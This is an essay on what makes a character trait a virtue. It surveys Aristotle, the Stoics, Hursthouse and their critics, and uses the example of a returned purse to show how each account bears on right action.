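# What makes a character trait a virtue: the main accounts and what each says about right action

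## The question: from a stable trait to a virtue to a right action

A virtue is an excellent trait of character, such as honesty, courage or kindness. Plato wrote dialogues on what justice, piety, temperance and courage are, and his pupil Aristotle put the virtues at the centre of his ethics. In China, Confucius and Mencius gave them a similar place. Interest in the virtues faded in the nineteenth century and came back after 1958, when the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe published "Modern Moral Philosophy". The paper attacked the two leading schools of the time, deontology, on which acting rightly means keeping to moral rules or duties, and utilitarianism, on which it means bringing about the most happiness.

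Few people doubt that honesty is a virtue, but philosophers disagree about why. Some say it is a virtue because honest people live better lives. Others appeal to human nature, to reason, to motives we admire, or to the good that honest people do for other people. Many of these philosophers also explain right action in terms of virtue, so their disagreement about what makes a trait a virtue can lead them to disagree about what to do.

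### Traits, habits and good impulses

A character trait is a disposition, so a person can have it without showing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* compares this to a sugar cube, which is soluble even when dry because it would dissolve in water. In the same way, an honest person is honest while asleep. The disposition must also last and hold across different settings. Someone who tells friends the truth but regularly lies to parents and teachers does not have the trait, though a person who lies once in an otherwise truthful life still does.

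Someone who reliably behaves honestly may still lack the virtue of honesty, because the virtue also depends on their reasons. Suppose a passer-by sees a stranger drop a full purse and returns it only because he fears that somebody saw him. He has done what an honest person would do, but nobody who knew his reason would call him honest for it. In *Virtue Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised May 2026), Rosalind Hursthouse and Glen Pettigrove say the difference lies in what a person accepts as a reason. For an honest person, the thought that keeping the purse would be dishonest is reason enough to return it, whether or not anyone is watching. Her honesty also affects the rest of her life. She looks for honest friends, brings up her children to be honest, and doesn't find certain stories about clever swindles funny. Hursthouse and Pettigrove therefore think it reckless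 to credit anyone with a virtue after one good act, or even a series of them, without knowing the person's reasons.

A habit can be as regular and as old as a virtue, but a virtue also shapes what a person notices, values and feels. Giving up honesty changes what sort of person someone is in a way that giving up tea after forty years does not.

A different passer-by might know that nobody saw him and want the money badly, but hand the purse back after a struggle because keeping it would be dishonest. He is a better man than the frightened one, but Aristotle would still not call him virtuous. Aristotle would call him "continent", or self-controlled, because he sees what he should do and does it against his own feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character*, the feelings of Aristotle's virtuous person agree with his reason, so he does not have to struggle.

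Many readers object to this because a person seems to deserve more credit for a good act the harder it is. The British philosopher Philippa Foot answered that it depends on what makes the act hard, and she also used the example of a dropped purse. If the finder is very poor, her circumstances make returning the purse hard, and doing so is especially admirable. If she is simply tempted to keep what belongs to someone else, the difficulty comes from a flaw in her, and overcoming it falls short of full virtue. These two kinds of difficulty are harder to separate than Foot's cases suggest, because poverty makes the act hard by making the finder want the money. Not everyone wants to make this distinction, either. Immanuel Kant thought that reason must keep governing feeling, and his account of virtue comes close to self-control.

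A kind child falls short in another way. She wants to help but often does harm, because she does not know how to help or is wrong about what would help. She might hide a painful truth from a friend who badly needs to hear it. Aristotle called such good impulses natural virtue and thought they need practical wisdom to complete them. Practical wisdom is the understanding, gained through experience, that lets a person with good aims see what to do in a particular situation. It includes knowing what is likely to happen to the people involved and seeing which features of the situation matter most, or which one alone matters. Plato's *Republic* contains an early example. Cephalus suggests that justice consists in giving back what one has borrowed, and Socrates asks about a man who lends out his sword and then goes mad. A just adult would know not to return the sword, though a child who had learned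 to return things would do so.

The courage of a criminal gives theorists a stronger reason to make practical wisdom part of virtue. People often remark that courage lets a desperado do far more wicked things than he could if he were timid. If that is right, courage is a virtue that makes him worse, which conflicts with the truism that virtues make people good. One response is to drop the truism and allow that courage is sometimes a fault, much as we call people generous or honest "to a fault". Another, which Hursthouse and Pettigrove take, is to deny that the desperado is courageous. On their view he is merely fearless, because courage requires understanding what is worth the danger, and if he understood that he would not be robbing anyone. This makes full virtue rare, since courage, honesty and kindness all need the same wisdom, and a serious gap in it will damage all three. Robert Adams,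 an American philosopher, finds this too demanding and lets traits count as virtues even when they are "frail and fragmentary".

Some philosophers think psychology has shown that stable traits of any kind are rare. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, begins with an experiment that the psychologists Isen and Levin ran at public telephones. They left a dime in the coin return for some callers, and an assistant then dropped a folder of papers in each caller's path. Fourteen of the sixteen people who found a dime helped, compared with one of the twenty-five who did not. In another study, seminary students on their way to give a talk about helping people in need were much less likely to stop for a man slumped over and groaning if they thought they were late. Doris concludes that "people typically lack character". In his view, they instead have local traits, such as being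 helpful just after finding a dime. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that there is no evidence for ordinary character traits at all. The main reply is that a virtue is more than a tendency to produce one sort of behaviour. A helpful person has to judge when something else matters more, so an outsider who sees only that she walked past cannot tell whether she lacks the virtue. This reply works fairly well for the students, who had promised to be somewhere, but badly for the callers, since not finding a dime is no reason not to help. Doris also doubts that anyone would want to fall back on an account in which virtuous people perceive situations well but act no better than average. The experiments bear on how many people are virtuous, but one can still ask what would make a trait a virtue in somebody who had it.

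### From virtue to right action

None of this yet settles whether it was right to give the purse back. Hursthouse (1991), in *Virtue Theory and Abortion*, connected virtue to right action in a way that most later writers have either adopted or attacked. Critics had complained that an ethics of character is about what kind of person to be and doesn't address what to do. She replied by comparing her theory with its two rivals, premise by premise.

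| Theory | P.1: an action is right if and only if it ... | P.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | accords with a moral rule | A moral rule is one that ... (for example: God lays it on us; reason requires it; all rational beings would choose it) |
| Act-utilitarianism | promotes the best consequences | The best consequences are those with the most happiness |
| Virtue ethics | is what a virtuous agent would do in the circumstances | A virtue is a character trait that ... |

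In every row P.1 is purely formal, because it ties right action to some other notion and gives no guidance until P.2 explains that notion. For virtue ethics, Hursthouse adds a premise between the two, P.1a, which defines a virtuous agent as one who has and exercises the virtues. She includes this seemingly trivial premise because critics tended to define the virtuous agent as someone who reliably follows the deontologist's rules, which would reduce the theory to a version of deontology. Her P.2 defines a virtue as a trait a human being needs to live well.

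A theory that defines right acts as what virtuous people do would be circular if it also defined virtuous people as those who do right acts. Hursthouse's theory avoids this circle because P.1a explains the virtuous agent in terms of the virtues, and P.2 explains the virtues without mentioning right action. In a footnote, she concedes that a wider circle may remain if living well cannot be explained without ideas of right and wrong, but she does not pursue the point.

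P.1 deliberately allows two virtuous people in the same position to act differently and both rightly. In her example, one daughter takes her father off a life-support machine and another leaves hers on it. P.1 also deliberately allows for predicaments in which no act is right, because no virtuous person could have got into them. The passer-by with the purse in his hand can apply P.1 by asking whether keeping it would be dishonest, without wondering what Socrates would do. This is because every virtue brings with it an instruction (act honestly) and every vice a prohibition (do not act dishonestly).

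Which acts are right therefore depends mostly on how P.2 is completed. Suppose somebody completes it with "a trait that helps its owner to get rich". Sharp dealing is then a virtue and scrupulous honesty probably is not. P.1 is unchanged, but the virtuous agent is now a sharp dealer, so it is right to pocket the purse whenever the street is empty. In the original case, where the passer-by thinks that somebody saw him, the sharp dealer still hands it back, as the honest person does. No serious theorist defends this completion, but the choice between more plausible ones can also change which acts are right. A philosopher who thinks that virtues are traits that tend to benefit society and one who thinks that they are likenesses of God may well disagree about whether a life of fasting and solitude is virtuous, and so about whether it is right to enter one.

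Other philosophers alter P.1. Michael Slote holds that whether an act is right depends on the agent's actual motives, and Christine Swanton holds that it depends on whether the act achieves what the virtues aim at. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can keep the utilitarian P.1 and add an account of the virtues that does not affect which acts are right.

Because of this last possibility, philosophers distinguish virtue theory from virtue ethics. Virtue theory is any account of the virtues, including those of Kantians and consequentialists. Virtue ethics is narrower, covering only theories that explain other moral notions partly through virtue and do not reduce virtue to something like duty or good results. Hursthouse used "virtue theory" in her 1991 title to mean what she and most others now call virtue ethics.

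### Recognising a virtue and explaining one

Hursthouse admits that virtue ethicists know in advance which traits they hope will count as virtues. These include justice, charity, fidelity and courage, and virtue ethicists would be alarmed by a completion of P.2 that left them out. This is less suspicious than it sounds, because recognising a virtue is different from explaining what makes it one. A mushroom gatherer can recognise a death cap by its white gills and the cup at the base of its stem, but what makes it deadly is a poison she cannot see. Similarly, we may recognise honesty as a virtue by noticing that we admire honest people and want our children to resemble them, but it does not follow that our admiration makes it one. The fact that makes a trait a virtue is its ground, and the theories disagree about what that ground is.

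A ground is also different from a motive. Honesty might be a virtue because honest people live better lives, but an honest woman gives the purse back because it belongs to the stranger. If she were thinking about how her own life was going, we would begin to doubt her honesty.

Disagreement over which traits are virtues makes it hard to recognize one. Almost every trait that anyone has called a virtue has been rejected by some culture or philosopher. Hursthouse answers that the same is true of moral rules, so deontologists are no better off, and that any theory must at some point declare certain people mistaken and find grounds for saying so. This is a fair answer to a deontologist, but to someone who doubts both theories it shows only that they share the problem.

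"On the Primacy of Character", a 1990 essay by the American philosopher Gary Watson, raises two dilemmas about what counts as a satisfactory ground for the virtues. In the first, a virtue ethicist must choose between keeping virtue basic and explaining it. If she explains honesty by the good that honest people do, virtue becomes secondary in a theory that is fundamentally about results. If she refuses to explain it by anything else, virtue stays basic, but she can no longer say why honesty is a virtue and cunning is not. The problem is specific to virtue ethics, since consequentialists never wanted virtue to be basic. Hursthouse's version seems vulnerable to it because she explains the virtues by living well. The usual defence is that acting virtuously is part of living well, so the explanation does not appeal to some separate good.

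That defence faces a second dilemma, about what kind of fact explains why a trait is a virtue. The explanation might use facts that a biologist could report without taking a moral view, such as that human beings live in groups, depend on one another for years, and have impulses to co-operate as well as to compete. These facts fit honesty, but they fit equally well a readiness to deal honestly with one's own people and cheat outsiders, so they may not settle whether the passer-by owes a stranger anything. The explanation might instead use moral terms, for example that honesty is a virtue because nobody without it lives a truly good human life. But if "truly good" already includes being honest, this only repeats the claim.

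Hursthouse accepts John McDowell's point that nobody can get the right idea of living well from a value-free study of human nature. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she and Pettigrove defend a middle position. They hold that claims about human flourishing are moral claims but that facts can still refute them, because what it is for us to flourish depends on what sort of animal we are, as it does for elephants. How far this helps depends on how much the facts rule out. They plausibly rule out the solitary life of a polar bear as a model for us, but it is much less clear that they rule out the life of a man who is honest only with his friends.

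The returned purse raises the questions of why honesty is a virtue and whether the man was right to give the purse back. The answer to the second depends on how one describes what he did. If he simply returned a purse, the act was right by P.1, since an honest person would have done the same, and his fear counts against him but not against the act. If he returned a purse out of fear of witnesses, a virtuous person would not have done the same, and a theorist who thinks that motives are part of the act will hesitate to call it right.

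It is harder to say why honesty is a virtue. The example is awkward for anyone who would answer that honesty is useful, because the frightened man returned the stranger's money just as an honest man would have. An account based on usefulness has to find something useful that the frightened man lacks, presumably in what he will do when he is sure that nobody is looking.

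## Aristotle and the Stoics: virtue as living well

The stranger lost nothing when the frightened man gave the purse back, but most ancient Greek philosophers would have said that the man himself was losing something, because they thought a person without honesty lives a worse life, whatever he gets away with. Their word for living well was eudaimonia, usually translated as "happiness" or "flourishing", and eudaimonism is the view that traits are virtues because of their relation to it. Unlike happiness in the everyday sense, eudaimonia is something a person can sincerely but wrongly believe he has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* compares it in this respect to health.

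### The function argument

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, argues that happiness is the highest good because people want other things partly for its sake and never want it for the sake of anything else. He admits that this sounds like a platitude. People agree on it but disagree about what happiness is, and the same man may say health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. To work out what happiness is, Aristotle asks in Book I, chapter 7, whether human beings have an *ergon*, a function or characteristic activity.

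1. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well, as a flute-player's does.
2. Human beings have a function.
3. That function is whatever is peculiar to human life. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, which leaves the activity of the part of the soul that has reason.
4. A good member of a kind does the same thing as any other member, but does it well. A lyre-player plays the lyre, and a good lyre-player plays it well.
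5. To do something well is to do it with the excellence proper to it.
6. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with excellence and, if there are several excellences, with the best and most complete.

Aristotle adds that this activity must fill a complete life, since one swallow does not make a summer. The Greek word *arete* means both "excellence" and "virtue", and it also applies to a horse that runs well. The six steps do not yet mention honesty or courage.

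Aristotle supports step 2 with little more than rhetorical questions. He asks whether human beings could lack a function when carpenters and tanners have one, and when eyes, hands and feet do too. But a carpenter has a function because other people need tables, and an eye has one because the animal needs to see. Unless a god made us for something, nobody needs human beings in the way that customers need a carpenter. The usual defence is that *ergon* means only characteristic activity, so step 2 claims only that some kind of activity makes a life a human one. But the argument also needs that activity to set the standard for how well the life is going. In *What's Aristotelian about neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics?*, Hirji (2018) defends much of Aristotle's ethics but sympathises with the worry that it depends on an implausible natural teleology, the idea that nature gives living things ends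 of their own.

Step 3 has attracted more ridicule. The British philosopher Bernard Williams observed that many things are peculiar to human beings, including making fire and killing animals for fun, and nobody thinks we should spend our lives on those. It is also unclear why being peculiar to humans matters, since reasoning would be no less important to us if horses could reason too. A better version of the step relies on how reason shapes the rest of human life, without comparing us to other animals. Aristotle gives some support for this version later in Book I, where he divides the non-rational side of the soul into growth, which reason cannot influence, and desire, which can listen to reason as a child listens to a father. People eat, fight and fall in love for reasons, so reason shapes a whole life in a way that making fire does not. But a swindler also acts for reasons, so the argument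 still needs an account of what it is to use reason well.

The most serious objection is to the move from being good to having a good life. A good knife cuts well, but cutting well does not benefit the knife. Peter Glassen complained in 1957 that Aristotle slides from what makes someone a good human being to what is good for that person. Part of Aristotle's answer comes in the next chapter, where he checks his conclusion against common beliefs about happiness. People who love horses enjoy horses, and people who love justice enjoy acting justly, so a virtuous life is pleasant in itself. This applies to people who already love justice, and Aristotle seems content with that, since he warns that only those with a good upbringing will profit from his lectures. He can explain to a decent person why decency is part of her good, but he has little to offer a swindler. Hirji suggests keeping two more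 modest claims from the argument: that exercising our capacities successfully is an essential part of a good life, and that the capacity to recognise what is valuable and respond to it is among the most important of these. Neither claim relies on a natural purpose, though the swindler can still deny the second.

### The mean, and acting virtuously

Aristotle places the familiar virtues in the part of the soul that can listen to reason. Desires and feelings can follow reason or resist it, so their following it well is an excellence distinct from that of reasoning itself. Excellence in thinking comes mostly from teaching, while excellence of character comes from practice, as people become builders by building. In Book II, chapter 6, Aristotle says that the excellence of an eye makes the eye and its work good, and that human virtue is likewise the state that makes a human being good and able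 to do his own work well. That is his ground for calling a trait a virtue, and Thomas Aquinas later built on it.

Aristotle defines virtue as a state that is a mean, or intermediate, between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency. Courage lies between rashness and cowardice, generosity with money between wastefulness and meanness, and truthfulness about oneself between boasting and mock modesty. The mean is "relative to us", which Aristotle explains with the example of an athlete's food. If ten pounds is too much for someone and two pounds too little, a trainer does not automatically prescribe six, because six might be too little for the champion wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Likewise, the right amount of anger or fear is whatever suits the occasion, the people and the reason for it.

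Hitting the mean therefore has little to do with moderation, and may call for fury at an outrageous act. Aristotle says some acts and feelings, including theft, murder, adultery and spite, have no mean because their names imply that they are bad, so stealing a moderate amount is still wrong.

A common and justified complaint is that the doctrine of the mean gives no guidance on what to do. The trainer's diet is right because it keeps the athlete healthy, but we need to know what standard takes the place of health in deciding how angry to be. In his definition of virtue, Aristotle says that reason determines the mean as a person of practical wisdom would. This helps only if we can say what standard such a person uses.

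In Book II, chapter 4, Aristotle considers a puzzle about becoming virtuous through practice. If people become just by doing just acts, they seem to need the virtue before they can begin. He answers that someone can write a grammatical sentence by luck or with prompting, without yet knowing grammar. He adds that virtues differ from crafts. The product of a craft only has to turn out well, because its goodness is in the product itself. But an agent can do a just act without doing it justly. To do it justly, the agent must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character.

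### Which comes first, the just act or the just person?

In the same chapter Aristotle says that we call actions just when they are such as a just person would do, which looks like the first premise of Hursthouse's virtue ethics. The Aristotle scholar C. C. W. Taylor takes this sentence to define just acts by the just person. Hirji argues the reverse, that a just person is defined as someone who does just acts knowingly, for their own sake and from a settled character. On this reading, the sentence explains how to recognise a just act: circumstances vary too much for general rules, so we do best to rely on a good judge.

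Hirji's case rests partly on the puzzle about learners, who do just acts before they are just. Their acts therefore cannot get their justice from their own character. This is correct, but it does not refute Taylor, because a learner can do what a just person *would* do, which is all his definition requires. Aristotle's treatment of the particular virtues provides stronger evidence. A generous gift is the right size, and right for its recipient, because of the benefit it brings. Courage shows itself best in battle, where a soldier risks death for the safety of the city, and temperance keeps desire within what is good for health. Just acts aim at giving people fair shares. In each case the act is good because of an end that Aristotle could describe without mentioning anybody's character. These ends also answer the complaint about the mean, since they guide the virtuous person as health guides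 the trainer.

On Hirji's reading of Aristotle, choosing a generous act for its own sake means choosing it because of what makes it generous. Someone who gives to benefit the recipient can therefore still be choosing the act for its own sake. Hirji takes Aristotle to be contrasting this person with someone who gives for a reason unrelated to what makes giving good, such as wanting a favour.

If this is right, Aristotle does not share Hursthouse's first premise, which philosophers call the qualified-agent account of right action. His explanation of why a generous act is good is broadly consequentialist, although he never asks anyone to produce as much good as possible or to count everyone's good equally. *Why Aristotle isn't a virtue ethicist* (2024) goes further, arguing that Aristotle is not a moral philosopher at all and is mainly concerned with how to live sensibly. Either way, Hursthouse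 cannot simply appeal to Aristotle to support the account of right action in her modern theory, on which virtues are traits a human being needs in order to live well.

### Whether virtue is enough

Aristotle thinks happiness depends partly on luck. Generous people need something to give, and some misfortunes, such as the death of good children, spoil a life however well a person behaves. His example is Priam, the king of Troy, who prospered for most of his life and lost nearly everything in old age. Aristotle says that a good man can never become miserable, because he will never do anything hateful or mean, but that he will not be fully happy if he meets with Priam's fortunes. On this view, virtue is necessary for happiness but not sufficient.

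The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, thought that virtue was sufficient for living well. Almost nothing by the early Stoics survives, so modern readers depend on later reports. Two of the fullest are in Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum*, a Greek collection of philosophers' lives and doctrines, and Book III of Cicero's *De Finibus*, a Latin dialogue in which the Roman senator Cato speaks for the school.

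The Stoics' argument begins with newborn animals, whose first impulse is to preserve themselves. Cicero's Cato says that infants want what is good for their health before they have felt any pleasure or pain. Nature governs plants without impulses and animals through them. In humans, reason develops later and takes over shaping our impulses, so for us living according to nature means living according to reason. A growing person who at first wanted food and safety comes to notice the order in a well-conducted life and to value it more than anything he wanted before. Cato compares him to someone who becomes fonder of a new friend than of the person who introduced them. Virtue is this reason fully developed, consistent with itself and in agreement with nature.

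The nature the Stoics had in mind included the whole universe. According to Diogenes Laertius, they held that the right reason in a good person also pervades all things and is identical with Zeus. Cleanthes, the second head of the school, took the nature of the universe as the only standard, while his successor Chrysippus included human nature as well. Someone who rejects the Stoics' belief in Zeus can keep their story about infants, but loses their main assurance that consistent reasoning will lead to justice, since a villain may also reason consistently.

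The Stoics claimed that virtue is the only good. One of their proofs is that whatever is good is praiseworthy, and whatever is praiseworthy is morally honourable, so whatever is good is morally honourable. Cato knows that critics deny the first premise and defends it by arguing that what is good is desirable, what is desirable is pleasing, and what is pleasing deserves approval and therefore praise. But a good night's sleep is desirable and pleasing, and nobody is praised for it. Cato gives a better reason when he warns that counting anything other than virtue as a good overthrows virtue. If health and money are goods, enough of them might make a dishonest act worthwhile.

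The Stoics called health, wealth and freedom from pain "indifferent" because they make nobody's life happier. These things are still "preferred", and a sensible person normally chooses them. Cato illustrates this with an archer whose ultimate end is to do everything he can to aim straight. Hitting the target is to be chosen but not, strictly, to be desired. Critics have asked since antiquity why anybody should care about aiming well at a target that does not matter. When Aristo, an unorthodox Stoic, held that all indifferent things are equal, other Stoics replied that a wise person would then have nothing to choose between. This reply shows that they needed preferred things, but it hardly explains how things with no bearing on happiness can be worth so much trouble.

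If virtue is the only good, a virtuous person has everything that makes a life happy. The wise man is happy even on the rack, and health would make him no better off. Not every Stoic agreed. Diogenes Laertius reports that Panaetius and Posidonius, later leaders of the school, thought a person also needed health, strength and some means of living. Carneades, a leading opponent of the Stoics, thought their dispute with Aristotle's followers was only about words, since both sides look after their health and would give it up rather than do something base. Cato points to the rack to show that the dispute is real. He is right, because the two schools disagree about whether a good person who sacrifices her health has lost anything that matters to her happiness.

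### Appropriate acts and perfectly right acts

The Stoics distinguished two grades of action. An appropriate act, or *kathekon*, is one for which the agent could give an adequate reason, as Cicero explains in *De Officiis* (*On Duties*). Looking after one's health and taking part in public life are examples. Both wise and foolish people perform appropriate acts, which deal with preferred things such as money and rejected things such as illness. A perfectly right act, or *katorthoma*, is an appropriate act done perfectly, from virtue. In Cicero's *De Finibus*, Cato gives the example of returning something left in trust, which is an appropriate act and becomes a right one when done "on principle".

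This resembles Aristotle's distinction between doing a just act and acting justly, but the Stoics drew harsher conclusions from it. Cato says that someone who has made progress towards virtue is as miserable as someone who has made none, just as a man near the surface of the water drowns as surely as one at the bottom. Only the wise perform right acts, and the Stoics thought wise people extremely rare. The theory can still guide everyone else, because the question of what to do concerns the appropriate act, and a person can answer it without being wise. A right act does not have to succeed, because it is completely right from the moment the wise person begins it.

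### Happiness first or excellence first

Aristotle and the Stoics both connect virtue with happiness, but there are two ways to connect them. One is to define happiness without mentioning virtue, then look for the traits that bring it about. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates seems to do this when he identifies happiness with pleasure and treats the virtues as means to it, a view Epicurus later revived. The other is to start with excellence and hold that happiness consists, at least partly, in exercising it. The philosopher Anne Baril draws this distinction, and the theologian Jennifer Herdt uses it in defending eudaimonism.

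Aristotle explains happiness in terms of excellence, since his function argument reaches happiness by asking what it is to perform the human function well. The Stoics do too, but they hold that happiness consists of virtue alone. According to Diogenes Laertius, they called the virtues both means to happiness, because they cause it, and ends, because they are part of it. Julia Annas, a modern defender of eudaimonism, similarly distinguishes the circumstances of a life, such as health and money, from the living of it. On her view, virtue is a way of living one's life in whatever circumstances one has.

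A welfare-first account starts from things everybody wants, so it can explain the virtues to someone who does not yet care about them. But the explanation depends on how things turn out. If happiness is pleasure or security, some careful cheats will probably be happy, and honesty will not be a virtue in them. An excellence-first account avoids this problem because the cheat's comfortable life lacks part of happiness. But it is less able to persuade the cheat, who can reply that nobody has shown him why happiness should include honesty.

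### Is eudaimonism selfish?

Critics have long objected that eudaimonism makes virtue selfish. If honesty is a virtue because it is part of my living well, it seems I should return a lost purse for my own sake. D'Souza (2018), in *The Self-Absorption Objection and Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, argues that none of the modern Aristotelian replies succeeds.

One of these replies relies on the difference between ground and motive. With that difference, the honest person can keep her thoughts on the stranger, but the theory becomes "self-effacing", meaning that she does best not to act on the reason that justifies her trait. Annas accepts this and thinks it harmless. It is hardest to accept on a welfare-first account, where a benefit to her justifies the trait and she could weigh that benefit against the contents of the purse. Hirji points out that it also fits Aristotle badly, because his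 virtuous person is supposed to understand the reasons for what she does.

Terence Irwin tries to show that other people's good is part of the agent's own. On his reading of Aristotle, we realise our rational powers fully only among close friends and in a good political community, and these exist only if people care about one another for their own sakes. Richard Kraut objects that my own good can give me a reason to benefit you, but not to do so *for your sake*. My good may also conflict with the community's. A good community benefits me, but it does not follow that I gain by every sacrifice I make for it.

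Hirji's own solution uses the distinction between a virtuous act and acting virtuously. Suppose a generous woman builds a house for someone who needs one. The act is good because it provides shelter, and that is why she does it. In acting for that reason, she also exercises her practical reason and her character, which is part of her happiness. If she built the house chiefly for the sake of her own excellence, she would not be acting generously and so would not achieve that excellence either. I think this is the best answer to the objection about motives, and only an excellence-first account can give it. It does not solve the problem of sacrifice, though. Aristotle counts health, friends and money towards happiness, so a generous person can lose some happiness by giving, and he has to hold that she is still better off than if she had refused.

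He defends this in Book IX by distinguishing two kinds of self-love. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* explains, people with the bad kind want the largest share of money, honours and bodily pleasures, which leaves less for others. People with the good kind most want to do what is fine, and when everyone does that, the whole community benefits.

For the Stoics the conflict cannot arise, because virtue is the only good and nobody loses virtue by helping. They also held that concern for others is natural. It starts with parents' love for their children and grows into a bond with all human beings, and a good person prefers the common advantage to his own. Cicero's Cato adds that if we valued justice and friendship for their usefulness, we could abandon them when something else was more useful. But if poverty is not an evil for me, it is not an evil for the stranger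 either, so a Stoic who returns her money gives her nothing that will make her happier. He can say that the money is preferred for her as well and that it belongs to her, but the only good in the transaction is still his own virtue, which is rather close to what the critics meant by self-absorption.

### The returned purse

For Aristotle, the frightened man who returns the purse does what a just person would do, but he does not act justly, because he chooses the act to protect himself and not from settled honesty. Whether the act was just is less clear than Aristotle's distinction in Book II suggests. In Book V, chapter 8, he considers almost the same case, a man who returns a deposit unwillingly and out of fear, and says that such a man does what is just only incidentally. This is a little hard to reconcile with Hirji's view that an act is just because of its end, whoever performs it. Probably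 both can hold because the purse ends up where justice requires, although the man was not aiming at justice.

The Stoics would say that the man has performed an appropriate act but not a right one, which is almost word for word what Cato says in his example of the trust. They would also fault his fear, which they counted as a moral error in itself, even if nothing came of it. In their view, he is wrong to think that disgrace is an evil and that the money would have been a good.

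The Stoics would be nearly as severe on the passer-by who wanted the money but gave it back after a struggle. He is not wise either, so his act is also merely appropriate, and his honesty brings him no nearer to happiness. Aristotle would say that he is not yet virtuous but is much better than the frightened man, and that by returning more purses he might come to do it gladly.

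## Hursthouse: traits a human being needs to live well

In 1991 Hursthouse defined a virtue as a trait a human being needs to live well, but she did not argue in any detail that honesty or courage fits the definition. She took up that task in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), where she calls the definition "Plato's requirement on the virtues". In *Morality and Virtue* (2004), Copp and Sobel say the requirement combines three claims: the virtues benefit the person who has them, they make that person a good human being, and these two facts are connected. The second claim depends on a comparison with other living things that Hursthouse took from Philippa Foot. Hursthouse means the claims to support one another, but one can test the first separately by asking whether honest and brave people live better than they would without those traits.

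Copp and Sobel take Hursthouse to be explaining what makes a trait a virtue. On that reading, a trait that did its owner no good would not be a virtue, however much it benefited other people.

### The doctor's advice

Hursthouse uses "living well" to mean something close to "true" or "real" happiness, the sort people want for their children for the children's own sake. She accepts that virtue is not sufficient for it, since a courageous act may maim someone for life. She also seems to accept that virtue is not strictly necessary, since some wicked people seem to have done well, such as the Nazis who escaped to South America with their loot and lived there without a guilty conscience.

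Hursthouse replies by comparing the claim that virtue benefits its possessor to a doctor's advice not to smoke. The advice is correct because not smoking gives the patient a better chance of good health than smoking does, even though some people who never smoke die young and some heavy smokers reach ninety. Hursthouse thinks that virtue is likewise the only reliable way to live well, even though it sometimes fails and vice sometimes succeeds. Copp and Sobel say that, on this view, a successful villain is like the winner of a fair lottery. A child may end up better off for being a little dishonest, but no parent could have good reason to expect it.

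Hursthouse adds that people act as if they agreed with her, whatever they say in an argument, because good parents try to raise virtuous children. This could be explained without supposing that virtue benefits the child, since virtuous children are less trouble and the whole community gains from having them. Hursthouse rejects these explanations and insists that good parents want virtue for the child's own sake. Copp and Sobel suggest instead that children may be so inclined to selfishness that parents have to overcorrect, pushing them hard towards virtue so that they become adults with a sensible mixture of the two.

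Another weakness of the argument is that it concerns *good* parents. They already care about honesty, and it would be strange if they did not want their children to have it, so their wishes are evidence of what they value. To learn whether honesty benefits the person who has it, we would also need to ask shrewd parents who care little about it or, better still, find out how the children's lives go.

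### Full virtue and a sensible mixture

Copp and Sobel grant that a person with no virtues at all will probably live badly. Most of us need friends, and someone who is neither trustworthy nor co-operative will have trouble keeping any. But this shows only that some virtue is better than none. Hursthouse needs to show that full virtue is the best policy, or at least that a life tends to improve with each increase in virtue. The need for friends doesn't show that, since a man can be loyal to his friends and cheat everyone else.

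They give the example of a promising college student who is thinking of leaving her studies to do social work in a desperately poor and dangerous place. They say a concerned parent would recommend a little less virtue and a little more selfishness. The example is not conclusive, because virtue includes practical wisdom, and a wise and generous student might well finish her degree first. But a defender who gives this answer whenever virtue seems to require sacrifice will end up with virtues that require very little of anyone.

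Copp and Sobel's other example is harder to answer. In a slave-owning society, a privileged person who goes along with slavery can expect a long life of comfort, love and achievement, while one who speaks out can expect hostility or worse. Hursthouse says that in evil times like these, most people cannot live well until things improve, and good parents will bring up their children to be more prudent, more detached and less trusting than they otherwise would. Copp and Sobel reply that even where nobody can live really well, some lives go better than others, and the life of the person who goes along with slavery may be one of the better ones. That life may even pass one of Hursthouse's own tests. She says that a flourishing life is enjoyable and satisfying, and treats what she calls the "smile factor" as a sign of this, but people who have accepted a vicious society often smile too.

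Nomy Arpaly has raised a related objection, that moral mediocrity benefits people more than moral excellence does. A speaker at Oxford's Ockham Society (2023) defended Hursthouse against this objection and against Copp and Sobel, reading her as claiming that the virtues benefit their possessor *from within an ethical outlook*. How far this qualification weakens her claim depends on what happiness includes.

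Copp and Sobel think Hursthouse's best reply is that the doctor's advice has exceptions too. Suppose a government imprisons non-smokers as counter-revolutionaries. Smoking would be good for your health there, but it would still be true as a generalisation that smoking is bad for people. Hursthouse could say the same about virtue, and she does say that it benefits people only "for the most part, by and large".

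This reply has two weaknesses. One is that people can often predict the exceptions. The citizen of the smoking state knows he had better smoke, and the slave-owner's neighbour knows he had better keep quiet, so the comparison with a lottery does not fit them. If they want only to live well, they should aim for less than full virtue, and so should parents who are thinking only of their children's happiness.

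The other weakness is that if benefiting its owner is part of what makes a trait a virtue, it becomes true by definition that virtues usually benefit their owners. Doctors can tell who smokes without knowing who is ill, so they can compare the health of smokers and non-smokers and discover that smoking does harm. On this account, nobody could identify the virtuous people first and then find out how they fare. Yet whether honesty benefits people seems to depend on how their society treats them. If vicious societies became the rule and people almost everywhere did better by going along with them, Hursthouse would have to say that justice had stopped being a virtue. Otherwise she would have to say that this could never happen, and it is hard to see what would prevent it.

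Hursthouse could avoid the difficulty by using Plato's requirement only as a test. We would start with the traits we already believe to be virtues and check whether people generally need them to live well. This reading has some support, since she describes the requirement as a framework for validating our beliefs about the virtues. But benefit would then be only evidence that a trait is a virtue, and she would still have to explain what makes it one.

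Hursthouse also says, roughly, that we would never have had our concept of a virtue if the virtues had not tended to benefit people. Copp and Sobel reply that what we need to acquire a concept may not be part of its content. We might have no concept of a star if none were visible from Earth, but something can be a star without being visible from Earth.

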